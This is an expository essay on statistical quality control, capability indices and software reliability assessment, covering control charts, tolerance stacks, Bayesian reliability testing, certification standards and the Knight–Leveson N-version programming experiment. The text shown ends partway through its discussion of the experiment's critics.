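# What Statistical Quality Assurance and Component-by-Component Verification Assume, and How Far the Assumptions Hold for Learned Systems

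## What quality assurance assumes about parts, tests and distributions

Quality assurance is the work of establishing, before people rely on a product, that it does what it must do. No manufacturer can test every item in every situation, so engineers have to infer how the product will perform in the cases they did not check. One main method is to test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The other is decomposition, in which engineers divide the product into parts, verify each part against its own specification (a statement of what the part must do, precise enough to check against), and infer that the whole is sound.

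Statistical quality assurance and component-by-component verification both developed around metal parts. *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), by the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineer Walter Shewhart, describes the early history. Around 1787, makers of interchangeable parts began trying to make every piece exactly alike. By about 1840 they set a limit on one side of each dimension instead, and by about 1870 they set limits on both sides, so machinists no longer had to work to unnecessary precision. Shewhart introduced statistics in 1924 with his control chart. Engineers now apply both methods to software and to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Neural networks are the usual example. How well the methods' inferences hold for these newer systems depends on a few assumptions, which are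 easiest to see in the case of a piece of steel.

### A hundred shafts

Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, use an output shaft as an example. Its key dimension is the diameter of the pilot, the short section that centres the shaft in the neighbouring part. This diameter may differ from the nominal value by up to 25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) either way. The plant made 300 shafts and measured the first four of every twelve. The resulting 100 measurements, in 25 groups, averaged 0.74 microns above nominal, and all were within the limits.

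An engineer can infer something about the other shafts only if the process is steady, and uses a control chart to check that it is. The engineer plots each group's average in order of production and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line. (The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean.) ISO's *Control charts* (2023), the international standard on the method, attributes scatter within the limits to many small random causes that are always present. When a point falls outside them, the engineer looks for a particular cause, such as a broken tool or a bad batch of material. For the shafts, ISO's factors put the limits at about −6.4 and +7.9 microns. The fifteenth group of four shafts averaged 12.5, so a particular cause had affected them.

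Once the process is steady, a capability index compares its scatter with the room the specification allows. With upper and lower limits U and L, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two common indices are

Cp = (U − L) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (U − μ) / 3σ and (μ − L) / 3σ

Cp ignores where the process sits between the limits, and Cpk corrects for that. ISO gives a Cp of 1.33 as the usual minimum.

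The index for the shafts depends on how σ is estimated. If σ is calculated only from the scatter within each group, it is 4.74 microns and the index is 1.71. If it is calculated from all 100 measurements together, it is 6.11 microns and the index, which the car industry then calls Ppk, is 1.32. Steiner and colleagues sensibly prefer the second method, because a customer receives all the variation, whatever its source. If the measurements follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the first σ implies about 0.2 defective shafts per million and the second about 50.

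Sampling error widens the range further. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives an approximate formula for the confidence interval. For an index of 1.32 estimated from 100 parts, the interval runs from about 1.12 to 1.52, which corresponds to a range from roughly 370 defects per million down to 3 at the nearer specification limit. Shewhart showed that an estimate from a small sample can be poor even when the distribution is normal. He drew eleven numbered chips from a bowl whose contents followed a normal curve, and used a rule from a physics treatise to estimate the range that should hold half of all future averages of four. Only 27 of the next 100 such averages fell inside it.

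### The tail of the curve

Nobody at the plant had seen a defective shaft. The figure of 50 per million comes from a distributional assumption, which is an assumption about how often each value occurs. Here, diameters are assumed to follow a normal curve even far from the mean. NIST states this assumption and tabulates the reject rates it implies for a centred process: 0.27% at a Cp of 1, 64 per million at 1.33, and 2 per billion at 2.

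The best-known number of this kind is the 3.4 defects per million of "Six Sigma", the quality programme that Motorola began. Weltman and Swink (2015) explain in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction* that the specification limit lies six standard deviations from the target, and that Motorola's managers allowed the process to drift by 1.5 standard deviations over time. The limit is then 4.5 standard deviations away, and 3.4 millionths of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. Weltman and Swink add that a real process may not be normally distributed and may drift by a different amount.

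Student's t curve with five degrees of freedom is a symmetrical bell like the normal curve, but it has a heavier tail. The tail is the rare and extreme part of the distribution, where serious failures often lie. To show how much the difference matters, the table gives the number of values per million beyond a limit on one side, with both curves scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Distance to the limit, in standard deviations | Normal curve | Student's t, five degrees of freedom |
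|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 24,700 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 5,900 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 1,070 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 290 |

The curves nearly agree at two standard deviations but differ by a factor of about 300 at 4.5. For the shafts, switching curves raises the estimate from 50 defects per million to about 3,300, and the difference would have been hard to detect from the 100 measurements. If the heavier-tailed curve were the true one, a sample of 100 would still contain no value beyond three standard deviations about three times in ten. Levinson (2015) jokes about a centred six-sigma process that delivers 580 defects per million, and insists that this can really happen.

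Real data show the same pattern, with the normal curve fitting well in the middle and unreliably at the edges. Shewhart reproduced the tensile strengths of 5,000 malleable iron bars from several companies. In the central band, the fitted curve predicted 970 bars and there were 967. Below 50,000 pounds per square inch, the range a designer worries about, it predicted 105 and there were 37. The error happened to be on the safe side, but a designer could not have known that from the middle of the data.

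### Did Shewhart need the normal curve?

A school of quality engineers replies that control charts never depended on any of this. Neave and Wheeler (1996) argue this most fully in *Shewhart's Charts and The Probability Approach*, and Wheeler (2019), in *The Normality Myth*, calls the demand for normal data the oldest myth about the charts. The original text supports them. In *Economic Control of Quality*, Shewhart (1931) considered deriving the limits from a known probability curve but rejected the idea because engineers hardly ever know the curve in enough detail. He instead used Chebyshev's theorem, which says that in any distribution with a finite standard deviation, at most 1/t² of the values lie more than t standard deviations from the mean. For t = 3 that is one in nine, far too loose to justify the limits by itself. He chose three because experience had shown it to be "an acceptable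 economic value". He later wrote of the iron bars that the shape of the distribution did not concern him, "merely … the assumption that a universe exists", by which he meant a stable process with some distribution.

ISO takes a middle position. It derives its factors from the normal curve but tells users not to worry about small departures, since averages of even four or five measurements are close to normal when the single measurements are not. This follows from the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent small effects approaches a normal curve. Single measurements are not averaged, so their distribution can remain far from normal. With an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, 1.8% of values lie above the upper three-sigma limit, against 0.135% on a normal curve. A reader who responded to Wheeler's article described the consequences in pharmaceutical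 plants, where microbial counts are naturally skewed and every alarm requires a documented investigation.

Still, the result is wasted searches, which a factory can decide to accept. But a defect rate in parts per million is a prediction about the tail of the distribution, and very little except the assumed curve supports it. Shewhart wrote in 1931 that estimating a defective fraction of about 1% from five measurements requires going through the mean and standard deviation, and that means assuming a particular curve. ISO warns that the true form of the distribution is important in capability studies on individual measurements. So the defence of the charts does not support capability figures, and it may even count against them. Neave and Wheeler hold that nobody can attach an exact probability to a chart's signals, because no real process is perfectly stable and nobody knows its distribution.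 If that is true at three standard deviations, where there are at least some data, it is hard to see how a figure at 4.5 could be more reliable. Without an assumed curve, the only guarantee left is Chebyshev's theorem, which allows up to 49,000 defects per million at 4.5 standard deviations.

### What passing tests can show without a curve

An engineer who distrusts the curve can throw the measurements away and count passes and failures. Suppose each shaft fails with probability p, independently of the others. Independence means that one failure does not change the probability of another, so that probabilities multiply. The chance that n shafts in a row all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

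(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n consecutive shafts without a failure would be less than one in twenty. So 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for 100 good shafts it is about 3%, or 30,000 per million. The estimate from the same shafts, assuming a normal curve, was 50 per million. Some of that 600-fold difference arises from comparing an estimate with an upper bound, but most of it comes from assuming the curve. To support 3.4 per million by counting alone, the plant would need about 880,000 consecutive good shafts.

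The bound makes no assumption about the shape of a distribution, but it does require that the tests resemble use. Steiner and colleagues describe a process in which the cutting tool wears. If the inspector takes five parts just after each tool change, the chart looks stable and the capability looks high, even though parts from the end of each cycle fall outside the specification. A hundred good parts picked this way bound only the failure rate of parts from fresh tools.

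The same problem arises when the shaft is in service, for example in a van's gearbox. The gearbox's operational profile is how often it meets different inputs in real use, such as gentle starts, hill starts and long motorway runs. Suppose the gearbox fails once in 10,000 gentle starts and once in 100 steep hill starts. On a test bench where 1% of starts are steep, it fails in about 2 of every 10,000 starts. In a hill town where 20% are steep, the same gearbox fails in about 21 of every 10,000. Engineers call such a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use a distribution shift.

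Tests can still cover situations that nobody tried if the product responds continuously, meaning that a small change of input makes only a small change of output. The engineer must also know a limit on how steeply the output can change, or else the test covers only the input that was tried. Suppose the shaft carries a stress of 300 megapascals at a torque of 1,000 newton-metres, the material allows 400, and the stress never rises by more than 0.5 megapascals per newton-metre. Then one test is enough to show that the stress stays within the limit at every torque up to 1,200 newton-metres. In general, if the tested output is within its limit by a margin m and the maximum steepness is K, the test covers every input within m/K of the tested one.

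### Adding up the parts

Two bearings, two spacers and a gear sit end to end on a shaft inside a gearbox housing. The length of each of the five parts may vary by ±0.1 mm, and the designer has to know how much the total length can vary so that the housing leaves enough room. Engineers call this a tolerance stack.

In the worst case all five are at the same extreme, and the total is off by 0.5 mm. That is safe and expensive, because five components rarely conspire. If the lengths vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, and the combined tolerance is the root of the sum of squares: 0.1 × √5, or 0.22 mm. Now let the five come from one lathe on one warm afternoon, so that they tend to run long or short together, with a correlation ρ of 0.5 between every pair. The general formula for n equal tolerances T is

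T × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

and it gives 0.1 × √15, or 0.39 mm. A designer who had allowed 0.22 mm as a three-standard-deviation limit would expect 0.27% of gearboxes not to fit. On normal curves the true figure would be about 8%.

All three results assume linearity, which is a stronger condition than continuity. In a linear system, each cause has an effect proportional to its size, and the combined effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. Lengths laid end to end are exactly linear, so a spacer that is 0.04 mm too long reduces the gap by 0.04 mm, regardless of the gear. Independence is a much less secure assumption here, though a factory can partly create it. Shewhart noted that under certain conditions a plant can tighten its overall tolerances and reject fewer products by randomising assembly, so that the parts of one bad batch end up in many different products.

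Reliability arithmetic is similar, with failures in place of lengths. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, and if their failures are independent, their reliabilities multiply. A gearbox with 100 parts in series, each with a 0.9999 chance of surviving its service life, has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving, or about 0.99. Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough, and then their failure probabilities multiply, again if failures are independent. If the gearbox has two oil pumps in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000.

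Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures come from something that stops both pumps at once, such as dirty oil. This shared cause occurs with probability 0.0001. Separate failures of both pumps add 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. The probability that both pumps fail is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the simple product. A third pump on the same oil would barely reduce it. The failure of several parts together for one shared reason is called common-cause failure, and experiments with separately written programs have since looked for it in software.

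Dependence between failures matters far less for parts in series. The chance that at least one of 100 parts fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, here 1%, however the failures depend on one another. Redundancy, which engineers use to reach very low failure probabilities, does require failures to be independent.

### The V-model

Large projects organise this adding-up with the V-model. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, traces it to 1993 and describes its two legs. On the left leg, engineers break the customer's needs into requirements for the system, then subsystems, then components. On the right leg, they build the components, check them, join them and check again at each level. For the gearbox, the left leg runs from "carries this load for this many years" to a permitted gap in the housing, to five lengths of ±0.1 mm, to a shaft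 diameter within 25 microns. The right leg starts with measuring parts with a micrometer and ends with testing a van on the road. *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine-learning engineering, describes the software version, which pairs each design stage with a kind of test: unit tests for single functions, integration tests for combinations, system tests for the whole, and acceptance tests with the people who will use it.

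The scheme allows for tests of the whole system, but according to *Quality Assurance Basics*, most developers put most of their testing effort into single units, and most testing in machine learning likewise concerns one model in isolation. Wu interviewed eleven practitioners from nine companies about the V-model for products with machine-learning components. Wu concludes that the V-model takes extra effort but fits the collaboration problems the practitioners had met, such as unclear responsibility for system-level tests. The interviews provide evidence about dividing work among people, but little about whether sound components make a sound product.

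That inference is valid only if the parts' specifications together imply the specification of the whole, and each part operates under the conditions its guarantee assumes. A guarantee together with those conditions is a contract. For example, a shaft lasts 10,000 hours provided that the oil stays below 120 °C. A gearbox whose parts all match their drawings can still fail if no drawing covers flexing, because the housing can flex and tilt the bearings. The series rule omits such failures because it counts only the ways in which a part can break.

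### Why steel usually obliges

These assumptions are often close to true for machined parts, for physical reasons. Below its yield point, steel deforms in proportion to the load, so its response is linear. Mass and heat capacity keep speeds and temperatures from jumping, which helps with continuity. A shaft's diameter depends on many small influences that roughly add, so the middle of its distribution tends to look normal. A plant need not assume the shape of the tail, because it can gauge every shaft and discard those that don't fit. A crack in one shaft does not spread to a bearing from another factory, and the parts touch at a few surfaces that a drawing can list. Designers also load metal well below its strength, so moderate errors in any of these assumptions use up safety margin before they cause a failure.

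Physical systems sometimes fail abruptly after a small change in conditions. A slender column carries a growing load with hardly any movement and then buckles, and a shaft that runs quietly at one speed may shake itself apart at a slightly higher one. Engineers can calculate roughly where both thresholds lie, so they know where to test and where not to operate. They cannot predict thresholds in software this way, because a single comparison in the code can send two neighbouring inputs down entirely different paths.

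## Flight software that may fail once in a billion hours

The flight-control computer of an airliner reads its inputs ten or more times a second and uses them to move the control surfaces. If it goes badly wrong, the aircraft may be lost, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think this figure is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

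Programs do not wear out, but engineers still give them failure rates because nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail, as *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains. A program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, but that input recurs only when the weather, the sensors and the pilot produce it. The failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile, as the gearbox's did.

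### Why a test of software does not cover nearby inputs

One test of the shaft at 1,000 newton-metres covered every torque up to 1,200, because the stress could not rise faster than a known limit. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explains why software engineers cannot argue this way. He is a computer scientist and wrote the essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for missile defence. A system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", as long as its components stay within their normal range. Older digital equipment was not continuous, but it had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer chips have very many states, but they consist of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has far more states than chips, hardly any repetition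 and no continuity.

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for tiny programs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need 585 years. A program may also pass a long series of tests and then fail. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails the next time, when its 16-bit counter wraps round to zero.

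Software engineers also cannot rely on the kind of safety margin that protects metal parts. Littlewood and Strigini note that such a margin requires continuity and an identifiable stress that engineers can increase. Software usually has neither, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Deliberately overloading a program helps find bugs, but nobody knows how to turn the result into a reliability figure.

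The argument shows only that engineers cannot assume continuity, not that programs never have it. Parnas allows for hybrid systems, which have a few operating modes and behave smoothly within each. A simple control law may well be such a system. Engineers can verify a hybrid system by analysing each mode separately, but they have to find all the modes first, and a successful test does not reveal whether they have missed one.

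### Counting inputs and hours

Counting passes and failures requires tests that resemble use and do not influence one another, but it does not require continuity. The classical form of this approach bounds the probability of failure per demand, much as the 3/n rule does for shafts. Littlewood and Strigini cite *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) for it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what the approach would require for flight software.

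As with the shafts, the chance that n inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ if each independently has the same small probability p of causing a failure. A program that receives K inputs per hour for t hours processes n = Kt of them, so the probability of at least one failure is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is tiny. The time to failure then follows an exponential distribution with a constant failure rate of Kp per hour and a mean of 1/(Kp) hours.

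Butler and Finelli require a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs, so the failure probability per input, p, must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure must be 10¹⁰ hours. Running several copies in parallel divides the expected time to the first failure by the number of copies.

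| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure, in years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

Even these times are too short, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement, the copies would have to run three times as long without any failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that a test can rarely use more than ten. The FAA's milder figure would cut the times to a tenth, but ten copies would still need more than 11,000 years.

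### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Engineers can also estimate a program's failure rate from its debugging history. In a reliability growth model, they record how the rate falls as they remove each bug, and extend the trend to the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan collected from a program labelled A1. At six successive stages of debugging, its probability of failure per input was 0.98, 0.107, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077.

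They fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of these values:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of the bug)

On this line, each bug has about a quarter of the failure rate of the one before. The 24th is the first to fall below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the first 23 must be removed. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and at ten inputs a second the testers would wait about 340,000 years for it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

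These times are close to those of the life tests because testers must find a bug whose own failure rate is just above the target to bring a program down to that target. Finding such a bug takes nearly as long as waiting for a failure at the target rate. For A1, the time can be reduced by at most a factor of about four.

The straight line is also an assumption that nobody can test. The six measurements span three orders of magnitude, and the line continues for eleven more. Even within the data the fit is loose, since the sixth measured rate is three times what the line gives. A line through only the last four points is much flatter and predicts that 68 bugs must be removed instead of 23, with a wait of more than a million years for the last. Deciding between the two lines would require observing bugs at those tiny rates, which is the testing that the model was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli's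 case still holds, because they accept the line for the sake of argument and still get impossibly long times, but the problem undermines any claim, based on such a line, that a program has reached one failure in a billion hours.

Other data suggest that assuming a constant ratio between bugs is too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command-and-control system during testing. After 40 failures, the testing had lasted 22 times as long as the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the later ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood's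 cautious remedy is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that reliability growth models often give accurate predictions when the required reliability is modest, and that engineers can check which predictions to trust. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) applied reliability predictions to the Space Shuttle's flight software, together with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and concluded that the predictions can increase trust in the software.

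### Adding what the assessor already knows

The calculations so far have used no information about the program's origin. In practice, an assessor knows who wrote it, how they checked it and how similar programs have performed. A Bayesian assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an assessor with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

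t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and about one chance in a million of another billion. Prior knowledge improves these odds, but only if it is very strong. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that the software will survive a million, must hold essentially that belief before testing. A good record with earlier products does not justify such confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same style of calculation gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed again.

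Specifying a complete prior is hard, and a careless choice can make the result dangerously optimistic. Since 2011, several researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 90% probability that the program contains no faults. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after testing, and the assessor reports that worst-case result.

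Suppose that the program has handled k demands without failure, and the claim is that it will handle m more. If it is faulty, let it fail with probability y per demand. The probability that the claim is true is then

(0.9 + 0.1(1 − y)^(k+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − y)^k)

If y were large, the tests would probably have exposed it, and if y were tiny, it would do little harm later. The worst value lies in between. When m equals k, that value gives a probability of 97.4%, much better than the even odds of the assessor without prior knowledge. The probability drops to 92.7% for a future ten times as long as the test, and falls back towards 90% for a much longer one. An aircraft fleet's service life is far longer than any test, so the assessor ends up with roughly the confidence held before testing, and the conclusion depends on whether the original 90% was justified. A mathematical proof of the program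 could help, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

Cautious assessment requires much more testing, even for modest claims. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only that prior's total probability in each of three ranges, the worst case requires between 39,000 and 47,000. After a single failure, the full prior requires 9,229 demands and the partial prior at least 52,000, and for some priors no amount of later success is enough. Salako and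 Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences the result at ultra-high reliability.

Recent work tries to get more assurance from each clean hour. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys a system in stages, so that safe operation at one stage supports the case for the next. The gain from old evidence is limited, however. In a numerical example for self-driving vehicles in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in a new setting give a conservative confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from an earlier, harsher setting raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off.

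### When the tests may not be independent

The calculations above also assume that one test does not affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster. One failure may corrupt the program's memory and so cause others. The inputs may also stay for a while in a region where the program fails, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather.

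Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build this doubt into the calculation. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x of failure on a demand and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent and a program passes n of them with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, a program either fails every time or never, so it passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x, and tests after the first add no information.

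The 2023 paper finds that a long clean run can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that the tests are independent and the program fails once in 10,000 demands, and gives a 10% chance that it is of the all-or-nothing kind, with a failure probability of 1 in 100. After 1,000 clean tests the assessor is 89% sure of the better program, but after 30,000 only 31% sure. Even a good program would probably have failed by then if the tests were independent, so the clean record is evidence that they are not. Assessors who assume independence will miss this, and Salako and Zhao find that such assessors can reach extremely optimistic conclusions.

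### Slow systems and rare demands

Testing is practical when a system receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. Butler and Finelli give the expected testing time to the first failure as RKt/P, where R is the number of seconds needed to test each input, K is the number of inputs the system receives per hour, and P is the permitted probability of failure over t hours. With R at 0.1 seconds and the same requirement as before, a system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years of testing. At one input a day it needs 1.3 years, and at one a month it needs 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time. Engineers cannot test flight control software to this standard because they cannot reduce the rate at which it receives inputs.

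A nuclear reactor's protection system is much better suited to statistical testing. It has to act only when the reactor approaches a dangerous state, perhaps once a year, so engineers can simulate many years of demands in a short time. They can also reset the software between demands, which makes it plausible that the tests are independent. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that the software-based primary protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The requirement could be so mild because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Aircraft designers have tried to get similar redundancy from several versions of a program, but Butler and Finelli object that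 multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if the versions fail independently.

### Two standards and a dispute over service history

Two major standards treat the failure rate of software in opposite ways. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety systems in general, except avionics and medical equipment, according to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011). The commission recommends statistical testing of software, and an advisory annex lists how much failure-free operation each safety level needs. The highest level, at 99% confidence, needs 460,000 demands for a system that acts on demand and 4.6 billion hours for one that runs continuously. Since 4.6 billion hours is more than 500,000 years, the method is impractical for anything like flight control, although the standard permits it in principle. Even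 supporters of the method criticised the annex. One of them, who helped write a proposed revision, called it "messy and incoherent" in a 2015 mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*.

In DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the US body RTCA tells engineers not to use software failure rates in safety assessments as they use hardware rates. It gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Certification depends instead on how the developers specified, reviewed and tested the software. Littlewood and Strigini had objected to the same policy in 1993. As they read it, regulators demand a very low failure probability, concede that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accept weaker evidence.

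The disagreement became practical when companies asked regulators to accept ready-made and open-source software based on its service history. RTCA and its European counterpart have directed a joint committee to write guidance on this. Daniels and Tudor oppose relying on service history. They give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on the next leap day. They call it fundamentally flawed to treat software as a series of independent trials with a constant failure probability.

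Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the example breaks the method's rules. The date is an input, and no test had included a leap day. An engineer who resets the program before each trial and samples all its inputs avoids both this problem and the counter problem. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call the leap-day case a textbook mistake. The reply is sound in theory, but it assumes that engineers know all the inputs. Ladkin recounts an experiment in which GPS jamming disabled a ship's radar. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component did.

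Refusing to accept any service history as evidence also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have had no software failures in decades. IEC 61508 nominally requires the company to rewrite the software before using it in a new safety-critical application, even though the new software would have no service record.

Daniels and Tudor trust the development process. They write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. A rough calculation supports them. Their fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. If its software never failed in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 failures per 100 million hours, thirty times the FAA's figure.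 Combining many types of aircraft gives more hours, but the result is an average over different programs, which is weak evidence about the next one.

Daniels and Tudor's stronger point is that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software trimmed the nose fully down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. A tester checking it against those requirements would have recorded both flights as successes.

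## Twenty-seven programs written separately to the same specification

Showing directly that flight software has a tiny failure rate would take thousands of years of testing. Engineers can try to avoid this by combining several programs with modest failure rates, much as a designer puts two oil pumps in a gearbox. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs all of them on every input, and a voter selects the majority output. Copies of a single program would not help, because a programming error makes every copy fail on the same inputs.

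Butler and Finelli calculate what three versions would achieve if they failed independently. The vote goes wrong when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, this happens with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If each version fails once in a million executions, the calculated failure rate of the voting system is three in a trillion, or about one failure in 90 million hours at one execution a second. By the 3/n rule, an engineer could show that one version meets its own rate by running three million tests without a failure, which would take 35 days at that speed.

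Without independence, the engineer has to use the full formula for the probability that the vote fails:

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so its failure probability is at least as large as that of its worst pair. For the system's probability to be below one in a billion, every pair's must be too. In the example, an engineer who knows only the separate rates can say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1 in 100. Engineers have to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as a single program of the same reliability would. Butler and Finelli concede that somebody may find a formula that avoids the joint failure probabilities. But it would have to describe how the versions' errors interact, and confirming that description would take even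 more testing.

Experiments can refute independence for moderately reliable programs, but they cannot confirm it for very reliable ones, because even a long test may show no coincident failures when failures are not independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair really fails together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch it for 100 years and would most likely see no coincident failure.

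### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used programs that failed often enough for coincident failures to show up. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program had to check up to 100 simulated radar echoes against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and use the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone, in Pascal, and were told not to discuss the project. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

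Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They counted a run as a failure if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program. All the inputs represented unusual events, and they estimated that a million of them corresponded to about twenty years of use.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This figure follows from the published failure rates, and the software-engineering blog Shape of Code also gives it in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and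 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes that a competent programmer could easily make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the answer in borderline cases. Others, testing whether three points lie on a line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities.

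### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They described the students' programming as casual, the acceptance test as too small and the problem as too simple to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The critics also said their own experiments had given different results.

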